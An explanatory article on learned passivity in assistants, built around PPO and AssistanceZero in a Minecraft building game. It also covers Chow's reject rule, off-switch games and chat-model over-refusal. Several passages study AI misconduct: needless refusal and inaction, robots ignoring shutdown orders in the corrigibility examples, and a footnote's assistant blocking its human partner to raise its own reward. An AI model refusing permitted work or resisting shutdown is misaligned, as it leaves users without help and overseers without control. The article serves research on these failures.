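# Why assistants trained on noisy outcomes learn to do nothing, and whether over-refusal has the same cause

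## How assistants learn from outcomes, and what inaction means

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a program to help a simulated person build houses in a block game based on Minecraft. Only the person could see the blueprint. By the end of training with a standard algorithm, the program placed almost no blocks, and the person built the houses alone.

Other automatic systems hold back too. A chat model may decline a question it could have answered, refuse a harmless request, or qualify a good answer so heavily that it is hard to find. A robot that shares the controls with a person may leave a bad steering command uncorrected. Any of these can be the right thing to do. *Warranted inaction* means doing nothing because no available action has a higher expected value, given the information the assistant has. *Learned passivity*, a working label rather than an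 established term, means doing nothing as a result of training even though that information supports acting. Telling the two apart requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

### Rewards, policies and the policy gradient

Lambert (2026) introduces the terms with a thermostat in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models. The thermostat reads the room temperature (the state), turns the heater on or off (the action) and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the thermostat learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

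The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The aim of training is a high *expected* return, the average over all the ways an episode could go. *Variance* measures how widely single results scatter around that average. Suppose an assistant places a block that is correct six times in ten, and that a correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. The expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so placing the block is better than leaving the spot empty. But the variance is 0.96, and its square root, the typical swing, is almost five times the expected gain. A learner would need roughly a hundred such placements for their average to be two standard errors above zero.

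Many systems learn from an *outcome signal*, a reward for how things turned out and not for each step taken. The learner then has to work out which of its many actions deserved the credit. *Policy gradient* methods do this by brute repetition. They let the policy act, compare each result with what one would have expected, and adjust the policy's parameters φ so that actions which did better than expected become more likely and actions which did worse become less likely:

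$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big], \qquad A_t = G_t - b(s_t)$$

Here J is the expected return and π is the policy. The gradient of log π is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the chosen action more likely. The *advantage* A, the result minus the expected result, determines how far the parameters move and whether they move along that direction or against it. The expected result b is the *baseline*, which can be as simple as the average reward in the current batch. Subtracting it reduces the variance of the updates but leaves their average unchanged, because b does not depend on the action and its effects on the different actions cancel out. It also means that actions are judged relative to the policy's usual result. If that result is −0.5, an action that earns 0 has an advantage of +0.5, and training makes it more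 likely.

Two algorithms in this family come up repeatedly. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which was used to train the building assistant that learned to do nothing, stops adjusting an action's probability once it has moved by a set fraction in the desired direction. PPO normally trains a second network to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is popular for teaching language models to reason, doesn't use a second network. It samples several answers to the same question, then scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards.

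### Assistance games

The thermostat is given its target, but an assistant often has to infer what the user wants from what the user does or says. Researchers have formally modeled this problem, called *goal uncertainty*.

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) models assistance as a hidden-goal Markov decision process. One of its test cases was a desktop assistant that watches someone click through folders and offers shortcuts to the one they seem to be heading for. In this model, the user and the assistant take turns. The user follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, which need not be a good one, and the assistant's options typically include a *no-op*, a move that does nothing. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the human a player too, who may give up some immediate reward to show the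 assistant what the goal is.

The name that has stuck is *assistance game*. It has these parts:

- a set of world states S, and a rule T giving the probability of each next state once both players have moved;
- two sets of actions, one for the human (A^H) and one for the assistant (A^R);
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
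- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ) and a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a randomly drawn state and goal. The human sees the goal, but the assistant knows only how likely each goal was beforehand. At every step both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the *shared reward* R, which depends on both players' actions. In the Minecraft game, the goal θ is the blueprint, and there are more than 10^400 possible blueprints. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier work had mostly used around ten goals or fewer.

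Nothing in this set-up encourages an assistant to do nothing. The human and the assistant share a goal, so the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though neither behaviour is written into the reward. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites an experiment by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game developed information seeking and question answering on their own.

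If the human's behaviour is fixed as a rule π_H, which gives the probability of each human action for each state and goal, the assistant can treat the human's next move as one more uncertain event in the environment. The problem then has a single decision-maker and one hidden component, the goal, which stays the same throughout the episode. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model of choice under hidden information. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general form of this result to Shah and colleagues in 2020, though Fern and colleagues had already treated their own model as a special kind of POMDP.

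In a POMDP the human's actions double as evidence. After each one, the assistant can update its belief about the goal by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{history so far}) \;\propto\; P(\theta \mid \text{earlier history}) \times \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

After observing an action, the assistant gives more weight to goals that would have made that action likely and less to the rest. Its best move is the one with the highest expected return under this updated belief, including the value of what the move would reveal for later decisions.

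In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot does not know θ. If its best estimate is one half, 90 of either item are worth 45 in expectation, while the mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. The robot should make the mixed batch unless its estimate of θ is above 5/9 or below 4/9. Goal uncertainty by itself therefore changes which action is best, but it does not make doing nothing best, since a robot that made nothing in this game would earn zero.

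Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that an optimal pair of players needs to consult only the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. A trained assistant may fall well short of optimal play. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the belief depends on the human's whole policy, because what an action reveals depends on what the person would have done if they had a different goal. A policy-gradient learner isn't given this belief, so it has to learn from rewards alone both how to interpret the human's actions and how to respond. Theory on learning in these games is young. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players meet repeatedly.

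### How chat models are trained

Chat models learn their habits differently. Each starts as a network that predicts the next piece of text. At that stage it continues documents and does not really answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with a similar question about Germany. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, and Lambert divides this stage into three kinds of training.

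In the first stage of training, imitation, developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the model to reproduce the answers. This stage uses no reward. If the collection contains refusals, the model learns to refuse the same way it learns to be polite.

In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a *reward model* to the verdicts. The usual version gives every answer a score r, chosen so that the probability of a judge preferring answer i to answer j is

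$$\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

The chat model then writes answers, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher scores. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In the last kind of training, the reward comes from a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a piece of code passes its tests.

Tülu 3, a fully published training recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for imitation, about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. The stage that trains on checkable answers has since grown much larger. Some developers now use it to train specialist models, then merge their skills into one final model, though the leading companies publish few details.

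In classical reinforcement learning the policy starts out random. A chat model starts out competent, and developers want to keep it that way, so they commonly add a *KL anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the starting model's behaviour:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the new model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is largest when the new model often produces something that the starting model almost never did. It therefore discourages new timidity, but it also helps preserve any timidity that the model learned during imitation. Lambert notes that many developers omit the penalty when they train models to reason.

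### The null action in each setting

The *null action* is the option that changes least. What it is, and what it earns, varies from one setting to the next.

| Setting | Null action | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Building game | No-op: the assistant leaves the blocks alone | Nothing for the assistant's own move, plus its share in whatever the person's move earns |
| Factual questions | Abstention: declining to answer for lack of knowledge | Depends on the marking. If only correct answers score, abstaining earns the same as an error |
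| Requests to a chat model | Refusal | The reward model's score for a refusal, which reflects what the judges preferred |
| Advice and open questions | Hedged answer | The reward model's score for the whole answer, qualifications included |
| Shared control of a robot or vehicle | Leaving the person's command unmodified | Whatever the person's own steering achieves |

Hedging fits the table only loosely, since a hedged answer still gives the user some information. The table includes it because too many qualifications can leave an answer with no definite claim.

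A null action is more attractive when mistakes carry a larger penalty. In the building game, a misplaced block carries a penalty of 1. Fern and colleagues analysed a case in which a wrong offer carries no penalty, as when the desktop assistant suggests a folder that the user ignores. In that case, an assistant should always offer something. They proved that if the assistant starts with N possible goals and always offers whatever suits the largest share of those remaining, the user will reject at most log₂ N offers, because each rejection rules out at least half of the remaining goals. For a thousand goals, that is about ten rejections. The proof assumes a competent user who accepts every good offer.

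A reward model trained on other people's judgements scores refusals and hedges, so they have no fixed penalty. The comparison with the building game also seems less secure here. The building assistant learned over long episodes, from a reward that depended on a partner's moves. Standard RLHF has no such partner. As Laidlaw and colleagues observe, it compares conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message, so nothing the user does afterwards can add noise to the result. The assistant is still uncertain about the user's goal, because prompts are often ambiguous, and the judgements themselves are noisy.

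The sources disagree on whether RLHF encourages or discourages hedging. Laidlaw and colleagues hold that it discourages models from hedging and from asking clarifying questions, while Lambert lists hedging among the signs that a model has been optimized too heavily for its reward model's score. Lambert attributes *over-refusal*, the habit of declining harmless requests as if they were harmful, less to the training method than to developers' guidelines for the training data and how they deploy the model, including its standing instructions.

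These forms of inaction may share a cause, but that is a hypothesis, and the right fix depends on whether it is true. If noisy outcome signals cause inaction in all these systems, cleaner rewards should make all of them act more often. But if chat models refuse because the people who prepared their training data favoured refusals, a cleaner reward would only teach them to refuse more reliably.

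## When doing nothing is the right choice

Whether an assistant is right to do nothing depends on what else it could have done and on what mistakes cost. Suppose the assistant holds some information I. Let Q(I, a) be the expected return if it takes action a now and then makes the best use of whatever it learns, and let ∅ be the null action. Inaction is *warranted* when

$$Q(I, \varnothing) \ge Q(I, a) \quad \text{for every available action } a$$

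If another action has a higher value than doing nothing, the difference is the value lost by doing nothing. *Learned passivity* is an assistant's habit, acquired in training, of doing nothing despite this loss.

The available actions include asking the user a question. "Value" refers to the payoffs the designers intended, which can differ from the rewards the system received in training. The assistant is compared with what it could do given its information, not with how it currently behaves. A building assistant is passive if a competent one with the same view and controls would do better by placing blocks. For a factual question, the information is whatever the model knows. The definition covers every stage of training, so a chat model that copied needless refusals from its demonstrations is also passive.

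### The threshold for acting

In the simplest case the assistant decides once. Success earns 1, an error costs λ, and doing nothing earns 0. If the chance of success is q, acting is worth

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q)(-\lambda) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

This is above zero only when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The result is known as Chow's rule. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes an optimum rule for when a pattern recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

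| Penalty λ | Act if the chance of success exceeds | Value of acting at a 0.6 chance | Value of acting at a 0.8 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −1.2 | −0.1 |

An assistant with a 0.6 chance of success should act when the penalty for failure, λ, is 1 and hold back when λ is 3, so nobody can call an abstention excessive without stating the penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the assistant only has to know whether its chance of success is above or below the threshold for acting, not precisely what that chance is.

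The null action must also score better than an error. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) requires the penalty for declining to be larger than the penalty for a correct answer and smaller than the penalty for an error. If declining is penalized as much as an error, as on a test where only correct answers score, guessing is never worse than declining. If the null action scores n, the threshold becomes (λ + n)/(1 + λ). *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison while a language model is still working on a problem. The designer sets a reward for abstaining, and the model stops once the expected value of continuing falls below that reward.

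Chow's rule applies to each question separately, so a model's average chance of being right can mislead. Suppose a model faces 100 questions with λ = 3. It has a 0.9 chance of being right on 40 of them and a 0.4 chance on the other 60, so its average chance is 0.6, well below the threshold of 0.75. Answering everything scores −60 in expectation and answering nothing scores 0, but answering only the 40 easier questions scores 24. The model should therefore decline only the other 60, since declining all 100 would forgo those 24 points. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that training with these payoffs can instead push a model towards refusing everything.

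### Asking and waiting

The assistant in the earlier example has a 0.6 chance of placing the right block, with a reward of 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Placing a block is therefore worth 0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant can also ask the user which block to place, and loses 0.1 for the interruption, then asking and placing the right block is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An assistant that asks first holds off on placing a block, but it isn't being passive, because asking is the best of its three options.

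Doing nothing can also be harder to justify when a question is easy to ask. With λ = 4.5, acting is worth −1.2, so under Chow's rule alone the assistant should do nothing. But asking is still worth 0.9, so doing nothing is not justified if the assistant can ask.

The value of asking also depends on how much the assistant learns from the answer. If it can only ask whether the block it has in mind is right, and must stop when the user says no, asking is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

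An assistant can also ask too often. In the original example, acting without asking is better once the chance of success exceeds 0.95. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, imagine a household robot that checks with its owner before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. This fault differs from passivity because the robot keeps proposing things to do.

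Waiting is harder to classify, because an assistant that waits takes the null action now in order to act better later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) studied an assistant whose user will reveal the goal later, and which cannot learn anything more about the goal until then. They proved that the best policy trades off the reward the assistant can expect in the meantime, averaged over the possible goals, against its ability to achieve a range of goals once it knows the right one. For example, a driver without a passenger should head for a place from which many likely passengers are easy to reach.

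To see when waiting pays, suppose that the assistant gets one attempt, that each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.9, and that the user reveals the goal at each step with probability p. The value W of waiting for the user then satisfies

$$W = 0.9\,[\,p + (1-p)W\,], \qquad\text{so}\qquad W = \frac{0.9p}{0.1 + 0.9p}$$

If the user is certain to explain at the next step, waiting is worth 0.9 and acting now is worth 0.2. If the chance of an explanation at each step is one half, waiting is worth 0.82. Acting now is better only when that chance falls below about 3 percent.

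An assistant that stands still because the user is about to explain the goal is not passive, unlike one that training has taught to stand still when it could be gathering materials that every likely goal requires, or to keep standing still after the user has explained.

### Deferring to someone who knows more

An assistant that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to let the user decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument. A robot is considering an action but does not know its value to a human, U. The robot can take the action, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

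A human who knows U and chooses well allows the action only when U is at least 0. Proposing is therefore worth

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

The right-hand side is the value of the better of the other two options. If the robot thinks the action might be good or bad, proposing it is strictly better than either of those options.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

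The extra 8 comes entirely from what Alice knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the human's choice is unrelated to U, proposing is never better than following the robot's own best guess. For example, they say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

Neth objects that the argument requires people's answers to match their interests perfectly. Suppose Rob is more confident and considers every value between −10 and 90 equally likely. Booking outright is then worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that it doesn't, Rob does better by booking without asking.

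One reply is that Rob is then right not to ask, as long as its beliefs are reasonable. Neth answers that the right starting beliefs would be as hard for designers to specify as the right reward, and the game was meant to avoid that problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) supports this answer with an example in which one robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function. The faulty robots ignore orders to shut down, and they cause losses large enough to make the game as a whole a losing one for the human, whatever the human does.

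The objection defeats any guarantee that a robot will always defer, and Neth stresses that a single failure could do irreversible damage. But the objection weakens the everyday case for asking much less. In the second hotel example, Rob has only 0.5 to gain by asking, so a small error rate is enough to cancel the gain. In the first example, where Rob is really unsure, asking is better by the same calculation until Alice's answers mislead Rob about 31 percent of the time.

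Deferring is a mistake when the assistant knows something that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code works on. Running the code has a payoff of 3 if both are old and 5 if both are new. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of −1. All four combinations are equally likely.

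If the assistant always asks for approval, the assistant and the person can get an average reward of 1. They get 1.75 if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, because a mistake with old code does little harm. The example assumes that the two cannot tell each other what they know. Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own.

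### Other reasons for holding back

A system may do nothing because its designers gave it a risk-averse objective. In the block example, if the designers subtract a quarter of the variance from the average gain, acting scores 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, which is worse than doing nothing. A perfect learner with unlimited data would also do nothing, so the training isn't the cause. Risk aversion can even discourage asking questions. Neth notes that agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes sometimes avoid free information, because evidence can mislead.

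In other cases the assistant lacks skill. It may have seen enough to work out what the user is building and still be unable to place the right block. If it succeeds four times in ten, each attempt loses 0.2 on average, so doing nothing is better until it improves. But it gets no practice while doing nothing, so an assistant that gave up early in training may be unskilled because it stopped trying.

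Designers also build in caution on purpose. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) presents attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for any action that changes its ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Doing nothing carries no penalty, so it becomes the best choice when the penalty is weighted heavily enough. In Turner's experiments, the agents were conservative but still effective. A copilot may likewise be designed to leave the driver's steering alone except in an emergency. Users who find such a system too cautious disagree with the payoffs its designers chose.

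Designers can make a robot more cautious by making it more uncertain about the human's preferences than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that such a robot defers more readily but produces less value, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. Designers may accept this loss to protect against errors in their own models. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) advises them to err on the side of obedience for this reason.

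An assistant that has learned in training to wait for approvals that seldom come is still passive, even though it asks for them. Suppose Alice answers only some of Rob's messages, and Rob books nothing until she replies. In the first hotel example, asking is then worth 18 times the probability of a reply, and booking without asking is better if that probability is below about 56 percent.

Freedman and Gleave describe a case in which doing nothing is the best move but disobeys an order. A robot plays 100 rounds with a person. One of its actions is worth −1 and another is worth 1, but the robot does not know these values. It proposes the harmful action first, and the person tells it to shut down. To maximize their shared payoff, the robot should sit out the round instead of shutting down, then propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave remove this conflict between payoff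 and obedience by letting the person reply "wait" as well as "shut down".

A program that never acts is right whenever inaction is warranted, so one correct decision not to act is weak evidence of good judgement. Researchers have to measure coverage, the share of situations in which the system acts, and check whether it rises when the system has better information.

### Four tests of cause

Knowing that a system is passive does not explain how it became so. The suspected mechanism is that early attempts go badly, the outcomes are noisy, and the learner retreats to the null action before it finds out which attempts pay. Four questions help to separate this mechanism from its rivals:

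1. Did the null action pay better than the average attempt early in training?
2. Can the system do the task when made to act?
3. Does less noise, with average payoffs unchanged, restore action?
4. Did the inaction arise during reward training, and not from demonstrations or design?

Test 1 checks whether the model had an incentive to do nothing, because a policy gradient favours the null action when the usual attempt gets less reward than doing nothing. Che and colleagues proved that, in the models they analyse, a collapse into silence can happen only if answering everything loses points on average. A positive result does not show that noise played a part, because the difference in average reward could have been enough on its own.

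For test 2, researchers remove the no-op from the list of actions or require the model to answer, then measure how often it succeeds. If it succeeds often enough to clear Chow's threshold, it had the skill and was not using it. Che and colleagues found language models that stayed silent on questions they could still solve. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have given up before it learned the task. Training a copy with the no-op blocked would show whether it could have learned the task.

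Test 3 isolates the effect of noise by removing the variance in reward while keeping the average the same. In the block example, researchers could give a flat reward of 0.2 for each attempt with a 0.6 chance of success, instead of 1 or −1 depending on the outcome. Reducing the penalty for errors would probably also make the system act again, but it would change the average, so it wouldn't isolate the effect of noise. A system with a risk-averse objective would also start acting once the variance was removed, so researchers need to check the objective before they attribute the result to learning.

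For test 4, researchers compare coverage just before and just after reward training. A chat model that already refused harmless requests before reward training did not learn to refuse them from rewards. They should also rerun the comparison without standing instructions telling the model to be careful.

Only test 2 is practical for outsiders studying a commercial chat model. The other three require training records, saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or the means to retrain it.

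## The Minecraft assistant that learned to build nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues published the training settings and results for more than twenty versions of their PPO building assistant, nearly all of which failed. That is enough information to apply most of the four tests. They attribute the failures to PPO being unable to learn from such noisy rewards, but their results support only part of this explanation.

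### The game

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. Placing a block requires choosing both a cell and a block type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment, for example because the cell is out of reach. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

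The blueprints come from an earlier dataset of houses that people had built in Minecraft. Laidlaw's team tested every assistant on houses it had not seen in training. Both players have unlimited blocks, which makes the assistant's job harder because it can't help by gathering blocks, a task that requires no knowledge of the house. Some jobs still require little knowledge of the blueprint, such as digging out the inside of the foundation once the person has outlined it, but final decorations require much more.

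Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and breaks that would turn the current state s into the house θ. If the players' moves lead to the state s′, the shared reward is

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

A correct placement or break therefore earns 1 and an incorrect one costs 1, while moving around or doing nothing earns 0. (The paper has the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward damage, but its description of the rewards matches the order used here.)

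In the PPO experiments, the simulated person was a network trained to imitate five people from 18 recorded building sessions. Its behaviour stayed fixed while the assistant learned. Working alone, the simulated person completed 70.8 percent of a house it had not seen in training, and placed or broke blocks 200 times.

### What PPO learned

The first assistant had a recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, so it could in principle work out the blueprint from everything the person had done. Over 1,000 test episodes, it built 0.0 percent of the house, and the person needed 203 actions. Laidlaw and colleagues then made three changes, adding each to the previous ones.

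| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Memory removed | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| Also rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| Also given a block-placing loss | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |

The researchers expected the assistant to do worse without memory and were surprised that it did slightly better. It still had some evidence of the person's behaviour, because its view of the grid showed who last touched each block.

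The block-placing loss is an extra training term that adjusts the assistant's choice of block directly, rather than through reward. Whenever the assistant places a block in a cell that belongs to the house, the term pushes that choice towards the type in the blueprint. Its weight falls to zero over the first two million steps, about 40 percent of training. Even with this term, the best PPO assistant saved the person only nine actions out of 200.

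Some of the assistants that shared the person's reward only moved around and took no-ops, while others placed and broke the same block over and over. That loop amounts to doing nothing, because breaking a block reverses any reward gained or lost by placing it.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out in a footnote that an assistant rewarded only for its own actions may gain by preventing the person from building. Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks and the two players would place 50 each if they worked together. The shared reward would be 100 and the assistant's own reward would be 50. If the assistant kept the person off the site and placed 80 blocks before time ran out, its own reward would rise to 80, but the house would be 20 blocks short. Such an assistant is no longer solving the assistance game. It also has no reason to do anything that only makes the person faster, or to leave a job to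 a person who would do it better.

An appendix gives results for assistants trained with 21 combinations of settings. Only two built more than 1 percent of the house. Both had no memory, received rewards only for their own actions and trained with the block-placing loss. Several others did more damage than good. The worst scored −14.4 percent, and the house ended up 62.4 percent complete, well below what the person achieved alone. That assistant trained without an *entropy bonus*, a term that rewards a learner for keeping its choices varied.

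The assistant that did the damage was rewarded only for its own actions, and those actions lost points. It therefore failed even by the measure it trained on, and was not obstructing a person for its own gain. A version with the same settings plus a memory built 0.0 percent. PPO's failures in this game therefore include harmful activity as well as inaction.

### Is noise the cause?

Laidlaw and colleagues see three sources of noise in the reward. The reward includes the results of the person's moves, which the assistant controls only indirectly. An assistant that is unsure of the blueprint will sometimes lose points on a sensible placement. And in a long task, the noise from many steps adds up. Early in training, they argue, the clearest pattern PPO can find in this noisy reward is that placing and breaking blocks tends to lose points, so it learns to stop doing both. They also suspect that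 PPO struggles because it must learn to predict the house and act on that prediction at the same time, from the same noisy signal. They present these explanations as beliefs, not as demonstrated results.

PPO can handle the controls and a long building task. When the researchers trained it to work alone with the blueprint in view, it completed 96 percent of a house within five minutes of play. But this result doesn't show how much of the assistant's failure came from the hidden goal, because the two learners also differed in other ways. The assistant worked with a partner, and it had about 5 million steps of experience, while the solo builder's published settings imply 32 million.

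The noise from the person's moves is the easiest to check, because rewarding the assistant only for its own actions removes it. That change raised the assistant's share of the house from 2.2 to 3.5 percent, each with a margin of error of 0.7 points. The appendix lists a result of 0.0 percent for what appear to be the same settings. Either the results vary a lot between training runs or one of the entries is wrong.

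Excluding the person's reward made more difference in assistants that also had the block-placing loss. Such an assistant without a memory built 0.3 percent of the house when it shared the person's reward and 7.2 percent when it didn't. Noise from the person's moves may therefore have hidden a signal that the assistant could otherwise have learned from. But the assistant was still far from useful without that noise, so the noise cannot be the whole cause.

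The task's length of 1,500 steps probably matters less than it seems to, because the discount factor was 0.95, so a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 8 percent of an immediate one. If an episode runs to its full length, the person places or breaks a block only about once every seven or eight steps. Those actions add perhaps three gains or losses to the assistant's result over the 20 or so steps that matter most.

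None of the 21 runs removed the noise that comes from not knowing the blueprint.

The claim that early attempts lose points is plausible, but the paper doesn't report rewards from early training, and it gives two different rewards for placing a block of the wrong type. Under the edit-distance formula, putting stone where the blueprint has wood loses 1 point, because someone must break the stone before placing the wood. In an appendix, the reward for a wrong type is 0. If an assistant fills an empty cell of the house with one of the nine solid types at random, its average reward is 1/9 − 8/9, or about −0.78, under the formula, and 1/9, or about +0.11, under the appendix's rule. Under the appendix's rule, random building loses points only when the assistant builds outside the house or breaks something it shouldn't.

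The assistant's early attempts were probably close to random, because the entropy bonus was 300 times larger at the start of training than after two million steps. The bonus kept the assistant trying things but also kept its attempts clumsy. As the bonus faded, an assistant that had not yet learned which blocks to place had a strong incentive to stop placing them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained two assistants without any rewards. For one, they generated 10,000 episodes of a simulated person building, deleted the blueprints and trained a network to predict the person's next move. When the network is confident enough, the assistant makes the predicted move, much as an autocomplete tool does. They trained the other further on recordings of an experienced player helping people build. Alongside a more capable simulated person, these assistants built 2.3 and 2.9 percent of the house, saving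 the person four or five actions out of 245.

An assistant can therefore end up building almost nothing in this game even without noise in its rewards. The way these two assistants chose their moves may explain part of it. The researchers used a low sampling temperature of 0.3, which shifts probability from unlikely moves to likely ones. A network that gives the no-op a probability of 0.5 and each of ten possible placements a probability of 0.05 would normally place a block half the time. At a temperature of 0.3, it would do so about once in 200 steps, because each placement is much less likely than the no-op and the low temperature widens that gap.

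Settings that made the assistant act more often would not necessarily have helped. The researchers searched 540 combinations of training settings for the assistant that learned from the experienced player, also considered higher temperatures, and kept the version that built the most. It had only nine sessions of expert help to learn from, so lack of skill is a likely reason for its poor result. This does not rule out noise as a cause of PPO's failure, but it shows how hard the game is for an assistant that cannot see the blueprint.

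### How AssistanceZero works

The researchers' answer was to learn about the goal separately from choosing actions. AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules and both players' aims. In the building game, the next state depends on what the person will do and the reward depends on a hidden blueprint, so AssistanceZero has to predict both. At each step it works as follows:

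1. From the history of both players' moves, a recurrent network predicts the house. It gives a probability for each block type in each cell.
2. The same network predicts the person's next move.
3. The program imagines many short continuations of the game, 100 per step during training and 20 in tests. In each one it tries moves of its own, favouring those that have scored well so far or that it has seldom tried, and draws the person's replies from its predictions.
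4. It scores each imagined move by its average reward over the predicted houses, then adds an estimate of what would follow.
5. It picks its real move according to how often each option came up in the search.

The averaging removes much of the noise from planning. If the network gives a probability p that stone belongs in a cell, the search scores placing stone there as 2p − 1, whereas PPO would receive either 1 or −1, depending on the actual blueprint. The search also still counts the person's share of the reward, so the assistant has no incentive to get in the way.

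After each batch of play, training adjusts the network's own choice of moves towards those the search produced, and its estimate of future reward towards the rewards that followed. It also adjusts the network's prediction of the person's actions towards what the person did, and its prediction of the house towards the actual blueprint, which the assistant never sees while playing. A further term stops the house predictions from swinging towards whichever houses came up most recently. In a smaller comparison, the assistant built 25 percent of the house with that term and 18 percent without it.

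AssistanceZero built 27.0 percent of the house alongside the simulated person from the PPO experiments. The person needed 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 79.8 percent of the blueprint. The network had learned a good policy from the search and no longer needed it during tests. When the researchers switched the search off and let the network choose moves directly, the assistant built 27.3 percent.

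### Tests with people

An assistant that helps a simulated person may still not help a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated people with real people, who finished 42 percent of a house in five minutes. The simulated people trained purely to earn rewards were far too fast, finishing at least 96 percent in that time. The networks that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 13 to 18 percent. A combination of imitation and look-ahead search finished 44 percent, and the researchers used it to train their assistant.

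Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation assistant trained on expert help, and with an experienced human player. The order varied between participants. Only the participants could see the blueprint, and nobody told them which assistant they had.

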